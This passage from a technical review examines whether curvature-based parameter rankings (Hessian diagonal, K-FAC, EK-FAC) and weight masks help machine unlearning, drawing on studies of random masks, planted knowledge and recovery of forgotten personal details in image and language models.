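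CuReNU needs the full Hessian and took 6,355 seconds on this small network, about a hundred times as long as retraining. CuReNUS replaces the inversion with a few gradient steps based on Hessian-vector products and took 36 seconds. Its printed update rule omits the cubic penalty, so the update may stay short because the method takes only a few small steps. On a ResNet-18, CuReNUS took 42 seconds, compared with 125 for retraining, but used twice as much memory.

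It isn't clear that second derivatives were worth the trouble. DELETE, an unlearning method that doesn't use Newton steps, did about as well on the clothing test in 0.9 seconds. After five successive deletion requests on the ResNet-18, DELETE had a retain accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 90.3% for CuReNUS. But SCRUB, which also doesn't use Newton steps, reached 90.7%.

A diagonal doesn't show flat combinations of parameters. Both entries in the two-parameter example are k, so dividing by them gives steps that are reasonable in size but wrong. A diagonal can also fail to show negative curvature. If two parameters each have a curvature of 1 and their interaction is 2, moving each by d in opposite directions lowers the loss by d², although both diagonal entries are positive.

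Individual diagonal entries can also be close to zero, most likely for the weights that unlearning methods are meant to find. Suppose a weight feeds a ReLU unit that is active only on Jane Smith's photographs. Its retain-set curvature is zero, and at an exact minimum its forget-set gradient is zero too, so the formula for the parameter shift gives zero divided by zero. In practice, training stops a little short of the minimum, and dividing the small leftover gradient by an even smaller curvature can give a huge, meaningless step.

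### Interactions within a layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, estimates the interactions between weights in the same layer and ignores those between layers. On a single example, a weight's gradient is the signal coming in through the weight multiplied by the gradient at the unit it feeds. K-FAC therefore stores two tables for each layer, one with the average product of every pair of incoming signals and the other with the average product of every pair of unit gradients. It estimates the interaction between two weights by multiplying the matching entries of the two tables.

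EK-FAC uses another pass over the data to correct K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along each eigenvector. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in language models, the storage needed is:

| Approximation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 16.8 million |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million |
| Every interaction in the layer | 281 trillion |

K-FAC's two tables are enough only if the incoming signals and the unit gradients vary independently, which is a bad assumption for specialised weights. Suppose a weight's incoming signal and unit gradient are both 1 on the same 1% of examples and zero on the rest. The exact diagonal would correctly give this weight an average squared gradient of 0.01. K-FAC averages the squared signal and the squared unit gradient separately, then multiplies the averages and gets 0.0001. It can therefore be better than the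 diagonal at describing a whole layer but worse at ranking the weights in it.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such simplifications affect the accuracy of influence functions. The researchers trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, then retrained them 5,000 times in each setting on random halves of the data. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing the data.

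More exact curvature generally gave better predictions. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table breaks down the gap between the full Hessian and K-FAC for an eight-layer network after 1,000 passes over the data.

| Simplification | Share of the error in the curvature | Share of the lost accuracy |
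|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 0.04% | 5% |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 8% | 47% |
| Replacing each layer's block with EK-FAC | 51% | 9% |
| Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC | 41% | 39% |

Dropping the interactions between layers accounted for little of the error in the curvature but nearly half of the lost accuracy. A diagonal also drops these interactions, which grew strongly with depth. After only 10 passes, however, using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian accounted for 72% of the lost accuracy. The differences between the methods also shrank as training converged, so a better approximation helps less for a well-trained model.

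Hong and colleagues didn't test a plain diagonal. It would presumably do worse than the exact layer blocks, which contain it, but it could do better or worse than K-FAC.

Evidence from larger models is less clear. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with and without sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. They used K-FAC without the EK-FAC correction because the correction brought no clear improvement. However, they compressed the gradients first, which may have changed how much the correction could help.

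*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that diagonal approximations are often inaccurate for unlearning because they ignore interactions between parameters. Its method, K-FADE, takes a few Newton-like steps that raise the loss on the forget set, using K-FAC or EK-FAC to approximate the curvature on the retain set. K-FADE rescales every step to a fixed size, measured by the expected change in the model's predictions on the retain set. This prevents the very large updates that Bui and colleagues saw.

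McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to a language model with 7 billion parameters, using one GPU. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 30.1% on questions about hazardous biology, but only from 58.4% to 57.2% on general knowledge. RMU, an earlier method that disrupts the model's internal signals on hazardous text, did about as well on both. But K-FADE changed the model's answers to unrelated instructions less than RMU did, with an average divergence of 0.029 compared with 0.053.

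The main comparison didn't include a diagonal method. In preliminary tests, McKinney and colleagues tried their own version of SOUL, which uses diagonal curvature, and found that the model lost much more general knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. This is the most direct evidence here against diagonals in unlearning, but they give no figures, and SOUL may differ from K-FADE in other ways.

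K-FAC and EK-FAC also take more computation than a diagonal. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), the time taken by the slowest part of EK-FAC grows with the cube of the layer's width, so EK-FAC is most efficient when many queries share one set of results. McKinney and colleagues found that in practice total time grew roughly in proportion to model size for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

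### Finding mislabelled images with a diagonal

A diagonal can be good enough for ranking training examples. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They used influence functions with a diagonal Hessian to estimate how much each training image contributed to the network's mistakes. At one threshold, they flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled images and only 0.40% of the correctly labelled ones.

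An influence score adds up contributions from all the parameters, so errors in individual diagonal entries can partly cancel. The gradients may also account for most of the result, because mislabelled images tend to have large gradients. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't test the scores without curvature or with the full Hessian, so the result shows that a diagonal was sufficient for this task but not that it helped.

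They also tried the method on chest X-rays with a ResNet-18, this time using the full Hessian of only the last layer, which is small enough to compute. The mislabelled images again tended to score higher, but were much harder to separate from the rest. We can't tell whether a diagonal for the whole network would have done better, because the data, the network and the approximation all changed at once.

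### Combinations of weights

In the two-parameter example, we could replace a and b with two new coordinates, one for moving them together and one for moving them apart. The Hessian would then have no interactions, and its diagonal would contain the true curvatures, 2k and zero. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to make a similar change of coordinates, then removed low-curvature components.

The curvature was computed by running about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of text through the model. In one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

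The table compares the curvature-based edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask over individual weights from a forget set, and with the edit that keeps the strongest components regardless of curvature. It gives the percentage of passages that the 7-billion-parameter model still recited word for word, with perplexity on ordinary text in the last column. BalancedSubnet's forget set didn't include the historical quotations.

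| Edit | Memorised training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| Mask over single weights | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Components with high curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Strongest components | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

Both edits based on components removed far more of the quotations than the mask did. That helps a developer who wants to reduce recitation in general, but not one who wants to remove one person's data and leave everything else alone. The mask didn't use the Hessian diagonal, so this isn't a direct test of diagonal curvature against K-FAC. The edit that ignored curvature did about as well as the one that used it, which suggests that working with combinations of weights mattered more here than measuring their curvature. Curvature made more difference in a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations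 remained after the edit that used it, compared with 39.6% after the edit that didn't.

### Choosing weights by conditional independence

*Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (Mehta, Pal and colleagues, 2022) chooses weights without using curvature, then computes all the interactions among them. The method repeatedly adds random noise to the image to be forgotten and records the loss and the signal in each unit. It then selects units one at a time, each time adding the most informative one left, until the remaining units provide no further information about the loss. Finally, it takes a Newton step that changes only the weights feeding the selected units.

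The computation needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so inverting it for only one weight in a thousand takes a billionth of the computation. One unlearning step on a ResNet-50, with about 24 million parameters, took around three minutes.

Even so, the Hessian of the chosen weights can take too much memory. In the face-recognition network that Mehta and colleagues tested, one layer has 25,088 weights for each unit, so the Hessian takes about 2.5 gigabytes for one unit and about 23 gigabytes for three. Mehta and colleagues therefore updated the weights of only one unit for each image. Accuracy on the person being forgotten still fell faster than accuracy on everyone else.

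To check their selection, they compared it with random sets of the same number of weights in a simple digit classifier. After the update, the gradient on the removed image was larger with their selection, which they take as a sign that the chosen weights mattered more for that image. They didn't compare their selection with the weights that have the largest Hessian diagonal entries.

Redundancy is a problem for this method too. When two units carry the same signal, the method selects only one, because the other adds no information. That is sensible for predicting the loss, but the unchanged unit may still let the model recognise the person.

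### When a diagonal is enough

The diagonal gives the exact second-order term for a change to a single parameter. It also works well for a group of parameters if their interactions are weak or cancel out, as seems to have happened in the early deletions of the 1989 pruning experiment. It is least reliable when an edit moves many redundant parameters in a coordinated way, as a gradient step on the forget set is likely to do.

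A developer who has chosen a change, v, can check for this by computing the whole second-order term, ½v·Hv. This takes only one Hessian-vector product per batch, however many parameters v changes. For 100 photographs and the ResNet-18, that is about 10 milliseconds. Dividing v·Hv by the diagonal's estimate, Σ hᵢvᵢ², shows how far off the diagonal is for that edit. In the two-parameter example, the ratio is 0 when a and b move in opposite directions and 2 when they move together.

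## Tests of whether the ranked parameters are the right ones

The weights with the highest scores may still be the wrong ones to change for unlearning, even if the scores accurately estimate changes in the loss. Researchers have tested the choice of weights in two ways. One test uses a mask, which is the set of parameters an update may change. Researchers replace the ranked mask with a random one of the same size and check whether unlearning gets worse. In the other test, they train certain knowledge into a model by changing only known weights. They then check whether unlearning methods change those weights, and whether knowing their location improves unlearning.

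### Replacing the mask with a random one

Habbati and colleagues ran the first kind of test on SalUn, a widely used method that ranks weights by the size of their gradient on the forget set. SalUn then trains only the top half of the weights, using wrong labels for the images in the forget set and correct labels for the rest.

The experiments removed one class at a time from a ResNet-18, for ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of CIFAR-100, with three random seeds each. They compared SalUn's gradient mask, a random mask, a mask made of the half of the weights with the highest empirical Fisher diagonal scores, and an update with no mask. Every version started from the same trained network and used the same loss, learning rate and number of passes over the data, so only the mask differed.

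All four versions stopped giving forgotten images their old label. But a network can no longer predict a class and still represent it internally, so Habbati and colleagues also examined the activations just before the last layer. They averaged these activations over five images of the forgotten class, then counted how many other images of that class they could recognise by their closeness to the average. The table gives the percentage recognised, and a lower percentage means that less information about the class remains in the network.

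| Weights updated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Half, by gradient | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Half, by Fisher diagonal | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Half, at random | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| All | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Early layers only | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Retrained model | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the Fisher mask did no better than the random one, and both left the forgotten class about as recognisable as before. Habbati and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of less than five percentage points as negligible, and they confirmed with a statistical test that the differences between these masks were below that threshold. On CIFAR-100, the results varied too much between classes to show whether the difference between the gradient and random masks was also negligible.

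A second, less noisy measure was the share of forgotten-class images that a simple classifier could identify after being trained on the model's internal signals. For models unlearned with the gradient mask, the classifier identified 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.8% and 87.4% for retrained models. Using a different mask changed the unlearned models' figures by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

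Habbati and colleagues also tried masks of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on three classes, and the gradient mask had no consistent advantage at any size.

These results are good evidence that a ranked mask did not make this unlearning method work. They are weaker evidence that all masks are equally good, because the masks had little room to differ on the first measure. On CIFAR-10 every version stayed near the original model's 94.3%, and on CIFAR-100 every version except the one limited to early layers fell to the level of retraining. A better mask could have stood out on CIFAR-10, but a somewhat worse one would have been hard to detect.

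### What the overlap between masks means

Habbati and colleagues explain the result partly by comparing which weights the masks contain. They measure overlap by dividing the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Two random masks that each contain half the weights have an overlap of about 0.33, because they share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters. The last column converts the CIFAR-10 figures into the share of one mask's weights that the other also contains.

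| Masks compared | Overlap, CIFAR-10 | Overlap, CIFAR-100 | Weights in common, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Fisher, same class | 0.83 | 0.94 | 91% |
| Gradient, two different classes | 0.40 | 0.41 | 57% |
| Gradient, forgotten class and retain set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Two random masks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |

The high overlap in the first row means the Fisher mask hardly counts as a second test. Its scores were squared batch gradients, which for large batches are close to the squared average gradient of the whole forget set. SalUn ranks weights by the size of that average. The CIFAR-100 forget set has only 500 images, or about four batches if the batch size is the same as in training, which probably explains why the two masks overlap even more there.

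The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the Hessian diagonal itself. Habbati and colleagues did not include the exact diagonal, although it should take only a few seconds to compute for the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class.

They conclude from the second row that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget. But two masks for different classes share 57% of their weights, when chance alone would give 50%, which suggests that most of the selection changes with the class. This doesn't prove that the masks are meaningful, because noisy scores would also produce masks that differ. Comparing masks from two halves of the same class's images would help to show whether the differences come from the class or from noise.

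The overlap with the retain set isn't a good test of specificity either. At an exact minimum, the gradients of the forget and retain sets are equal and opposite, so ranking weights by gradient size would give the same mask for both, even if some weights mattered only for the forgotten class. The low overlap here suggests that the trained network was some distance from a minimum, or that the gradients were computed on a different sample or version of the images than the network was trained on.

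Habbati and colleagues also report that the gradient mask overlaps with an independently drawn random mask exactly as much as expected by chance. This is true of any mask, however well chosen, because the random mask is drawn without reference to the other mask's contents.

### Where the gradients are

Their other explanation is that the gradients are concentrated late in the network. The last two of the four groups of layers, together with the final classifier, account for about 92% of the squared forget-set gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that any mask therefore changes much the same part of the network.

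But these late layers also contain about 94% of the network's parameters, so a random mask selects mostly late-layer weights. The average squared gradient is slightly larger for early weights than for late ones on CIFAR-10, and more than three times as large on CIFAR-100. The gradient of the loss used for unlearning is more concentrated in the late layers, which hold 99% of it on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100.

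To test the explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the last group of layers and the classifier, and trained only the remaining 24.8% of the parameters. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so unlearning in this sense doesn't require changing the late layers. Training took longer to converge, typically two or three passes on CIFAR-100 instead of one.

The location of the update did affect one internal measure. When only early layers were updated, 59.0% of the forgotten CIFAR-100 images were still recognisable by their closeness to the average, compared with about 26% for the masks that included late layers. The simple classifier, however, identified about as many images as before. The choice of layers can therefore matter even where the choice of weights within them does not, although here it changed how the forgotten images were arranged more than whether the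 network could tell them apart.

### A possible problem with the labels

The mistakes after unlearning suggest another reason why the forgotten class remained so recognisable. The networks labelled most airplanes as automobiles, most automobiles as birds, and so on through the alphabetical list of CIFAR-10 classes, and most trucks as airplanes. On CIFAR-100, the three versions that Habbati and colleagues compared had the same most common mistake for six of the ten classes, and each time it was the next class in the list.

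Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way the network arranges similar classes. It seems much more likely that the program gave each forgotten image the next label in the list instead of the random wrong label the paper describes. Training the network to call every airplane an automobile gives it no reason to stop treating airplanes as a group, whereas random labels would at least push different airplanes toward different classes.

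All the masks were tested with the same labels, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the method may have had little chance of erasing the class with any mask.

### What the random mask leaves untested

The experiment covers only the removal of whole classes, where the forget set is large and its examples have much in common, so it doesn't test the removal of, for example, a hundred photographs of one person. It also provides little evidence about methods such as selective synaptic dampening, which compare the forget set with the rest of the data. Habbati and colleagues tried a mask based on the difference between the average forget-set and retain-set gradients, but only for one class and one seed, and it was not noticeably more specific.

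Dampening is also less likely to work if the wrong weights are selected. SalUn trains the selected weights, and training can reduce forget-set accuracy with almost any large set of them. Dampening only multiplies each selected weight by a fixed number, with no training afterwards, so if it shrank a random 1.7% of the weights, the effect would not be targeted at the forget set. In the pruning tests by Li and colleagues, where the selected weights were deleted, ranking by squared gradients did much better than choosing at random.

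A mask might also be useful because it protects other data, an effect that internal measures of the forgotten class can't show. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* argues that a badly chosen mask mainly harms retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. For each forgotten example, it finds the retained example of the same class with the most similar internal signals, and includes these neighbours when scoring the parameters. Average accuracy on the retain set could hide damage to such a small group.

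### Gains from choosing channels

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its method, Deletion by Example Localization, multiplies each weight by its gradient on the forget set and averages the products over each channel, the group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs. It then trains only the channels with the highest averages on the retain set.

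The idea of scoring whole channels comes from research on where networks memorise individual examples. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that memorisation of an example is often confined to around five neurons or channels. If that is right, channel scores could identify where an example is memorised. Averaging over the hundreds of weights in a channel should also remove much of the noise in single-weight scores.

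Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report that their ranking beat earlier ones on unlearning and test accuracy, and that it worked well with several unlearning algorithms. The complete method also balanced forgetting and accuracy better than earlier methods across datasets, forget sets and measures.

This is evidence that the choice of weights can matter. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Habbati and colleagues, because the two papers used different rankings and different measures of success. A mask can improve the balance between forgetting and test accuracy without making a forgotten class any harder to recognise from the network's internal signals.

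The method may also depend more on which parameters are selected. The 2024 preprint describes resetting the selected parameters before training them, although the abstract of the published version mentions only the training. Resetting a weight erases whatever it contributed, so if the wrong channels are reset, training has to repair the damage. Training from the existing values can leave much of the old solution in place.

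The score doesn't use second derivatives, so the result supports selecting parameters, including selecting them as groups of weights, but it doesn't support using the Hessian diagonal to select them.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

All these tests evaluate a mask by what happens after an update. The alternative is to decide in advance where the network will store the data.

Maini and colleagues trained image classifiers with a form of dropout, a technique that switches off some neurons during training, to steer the memorisation of individual examples into neurons chosen beforehand. Switching those neurons off afterwards reduced accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. This shows that a network can be trained to keep memorised examples in known neurons, but ordinary networks are not trained this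 way.

In 2024 Chang, Thomason and Jia applied the approach to language models to test methods meant to locate memorised text. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Chang's team chose a percentage of the neurons in each layer and made the model memorise certain passages by training only the weights of those neurons. They also found that the neurons such methods pick out are largely shared between memorised passages, so a list made for one passage would contain many neurons that matter for others.

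Chang and colleagues did not mix the passages with ordinary text during training, and they did not test unlearning on their models. Two later studies did test unlearning on planted knowledge, and their findings seem at first to conflict on whether it helps to know where the knowledge is stored.

### Random regions in language models

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) began with a random control. They had two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, forget 10% of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors.

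They ranked value vectors instead of single weights. Each layer of these models has a block in which many hidden units respond to the text, and a unit's value vector is the list of weights through which it affects the block's output. Earlier research suggests that these vectors store facts. Lee and colleagues selected 10% of them with each of three methods:

- Activations, which Chang and colleagues had tested, multiplies the strength of a unit's response by the length of its value vector.
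- MemFlex selects vectors with a large forget-set gradient that points in a different direction from the retain-set gradient.
- WAGLE combines the weights with both gradients. Lee and colleagues averaged its scores over each vector.

They then trained only the selected vectors with negative preference optimisation, and compared the results with training a random 10%.

Unlearning methods usually make a model forget more when they also damage it more, so comparing them at one arbitrary stopping point can be misleading. Lee and colleagues trained each model until it had forgotten nearly everything, then mixed its parameters with the original ones in different proportions to get a series of models ranging from barely changed to fully unlearned.

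Two numbers summarise each series. The first is the area under a curve that plots how much the model forgets against how much it retains, using extraction strength, and a larger area is better. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that a model can complete by itself. If it needs the first three words of a ten-word answer to get the rest right, the strength is about 0.7. The second number is forget quality, TOFU's score for similarity to a retrained model, measured when the model has kept 95% of its general usefulness. The best possible score is zero.

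| Vectors trained | Area, Llama 3.1 8B | Forget quality, Llama 3.1 8B | Area, OLMo 2 7B | Forget quality, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best on every measure, though some of their leads are too small to mean much. Their lead over WAGLE in area on Llama, for example, is within the variation between random seeds.

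The learning rates that Lee and colleagues list for this test suggest that the rankings did find sensitive vectors. The researchers adjusted the rate until each model had forgotten nearly everything, and random vectors needed a rate six times as high as the vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE. A small change to the ranked vectors apparently affected the forgotten answers more than the same change to random vectors, but it also affected everything else more.

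WAGLE normally scores single weights, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with single weights, training the top 80% as the WAGLE paper recommends. Random selection again did slightly better, with an area of 0.536 against 0.532 and a forget quality of −11.40 against −13.54. This test of the ranking is not very demanding, because any two masks that each cover 80% of the weights share at least three quarters of their weights. With 5% of the value vectors, or with RMU as the unlearning method, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection but a worse forget quality.

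Of the methods in these tests, WAGLE comes closest to using the Hessian diagonal, but it uses only an estimate of the diagonal's average entry, so these results don't test ranking parameters by curvature.

### Updating the true region

Random selection might have won only because all three rankings were wrong. To find out, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set in a known place:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its parameters. This model is the reference for successful unlearning, because it never saw the forget set.
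2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by changing only those vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by training the vectors that had learned it and once by training a different random 10%.

The table gives results for Llama with four unlearning losses. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on the forgotten answers, mainly on the words the model is most confident about. Preference optimisation trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

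| Loss | Area, other vectors | Area, true vectors | Forget quality, other vectors | Forget quality, true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| Negative preference | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |

Knowing the right place gave no consistent advantage. The results for OLMo were similar, and none of the 16 comparisons was close to statistically significant (all p-values were at least 0.31). In a further test with invented personal records, the areas were 0.482 for the true vectors and 0.473 for other vectors.

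A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, and Lee and colleagues, unlike Habbati and colleagues, did not run an equivalence test. With five seeds, they could have missed a moderate difference in forget quality, which varied by as much as 1.9 between seeds. The areas are more convincing, because their average difference is less than 0.01 in every row.

The unlearning losses depend only on the model's answers, so training with them might not exploit the true location. Lee and colleagues therefore tried the more direct target of matching the output of each layer's block to that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as training the right ones.

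That is possible because parameters can be redundant. If a model's predictions depend only on a + b, and learning the forget set raised a by 0.2, then lowering b by 0.2 restores the old predictions, even though a keeps its raised value.

### Personal details in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues created LACUNA to test whether unlearning methods change the weights that learned the data to be forgotten. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and made-up profiles of 1,200 people, including details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers.

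They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the last two layers and a few other parts of the model. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models could not memorise the profiles reliably.

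After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by the size of its change, by whether the change reversed what the weight had learned, and by how the change compared with that in a model that had learned the profiles without masks. They then calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. The AUC is 0.5 for an update that ignores location and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. For each method, they reported whichever score made it look most precise.

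They tested MemFlex, AlphaEdit (which edits layers thought to store facts) and SimNPO (a newer form of negative preference optimisation that can change any weight). They also tested an oracle that was given the correct mask and trained only the weights in it, raising the loss on the forgotten details and lowering it on the retained ones. The table shows the results for email addresses. The accuracy columns give the percentage of words or word fragments in the answers that the model still predicted correctly.

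| Method | Forgotten, 1B | Retained, 1B | AUC, 1B | Forgotten, 7B | Retained, 7B | AUC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.911 |

No existing method did much better than chance at changing the right weights. Across all four kinds of personal detail and both models, the highest AUC was 0.516. AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit only certain parts of the model, but they were no more precise when Boglioni and colleagues considered only the weights in those parts.

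The oracle could change only the correct weights, so its high AUC is not a finding about unlearning. If 17% of those weights never changed, they would tie with the weights outside the mask, and the AUC would be about 0.915.

The oracle's simple loss worked well. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 28.8 for SimNPO. In the email test, however, MemFlex matched the oracle on both forgetting and general knowledge with an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level. A method can therefore suppress the answers without finding the weights that learned them.

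Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of invented people, asked it about the forgotten people 200 times, and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

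The pattern was less clear for other details. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its changes were spread almost evenly over the model. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. SimNPO and the oracle often leaked the same profiles, which suggests that some details are hard to remove with any method.

### How both results can hold

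Lee and colleagues found no benefit from updating the right region, but in tests by Boglioni and colleagues, the method given the right set of weights did best. The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between what a model forgets and what it retains, and did not try to recover the forgotten answers. Boglioni and colleagues also measured where the changes occurred and whether further training reversed them.

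A compensating change elsewhere in the model would do well on the first kind of measure and badly on the second. In the example with a + b, lowering b hides the effect of the change in a, so the forgotten answer returns if later training raises b again. Returning a to its old value removes that effect, so a later change in b can't bring the answer back.

The planted regions also differed. Lee and colleagues used whole value vectors, all in the same type of layer, and the wrong region was another 10% of those vectors. One group of vectors may easily compensate for another. In LACUNA, the forget set occupied three random masks of individual weights, which were scattered through most of the model and made up about 15% of the weights eligible for masking.

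But the evidence that precision itself made the oracle better is incomplete. The oracle differed from the other methods in its loss and in how many weights it could change, as well as in where those weights were. Boglioni and colleagues did not run the same loss on a random mask of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the oracle's resistance to leaking came from changing the right weights. Lee and colleagues used this control but did not run the attack.

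Both experiments also use artificially planted knowledge. After ordinary training, knowledge may not be confined to a small region that a ranking could find. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained normally. Boglioni and colleagues accept that storage may not be very localised in ordinary models, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the start.

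### Whether curvature would find planted weights

Neither study ranked single weights by the Hessian diagonal, and no later study seems to have done so on planted knowledge. The closest is *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which audits language models after unlearning by using random probes to estimate the Hessian diagonal on a chosen collection of text. A large change in the diagonal indicates that the curvature of the loss on that text has changed. TRIAGE doesn't use the diagonal to choose which weights to change, so it can't show whether the weights with the highest entries are the right ones.

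We can still roughly predict the results on LACUNA. For a single example, a weight's curvature is x²h(a), the squared incoming signal times the curvature at the unit the weight feeds. Neither factor depends directly on the weight's value or on which text changed it. Two weights that feed the same unit and receive equally strong signals therefore have the same curvature, even if one stores Jane Smith's phone number and the other stores nothing about her.

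LACUNA's masks are random, so there is no particular reason for the weights that learned the forget set to receive stronger signals or feed more sensitive units. About 100 of a unit's 2,048 incoming weights come from each group. Language models apply each weight at many positions in a text, which adds terms to the formula, but those terms also depend on the signals and the units, not on the weight's history. The Hessian diagonal would therefore probably score only slightly above 0.5.

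The same reasoning applies to squared gradients and to the ratio of forget-set to retain-set scores. Multiplying the curvature by θ², as in pruning, would help only if learning the profiles had made the chosen weights unusually large or small. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to look for such differences in the distribution of the weights. It scored 0.485, where guessing scores 0.438 and a perfect result is 1.
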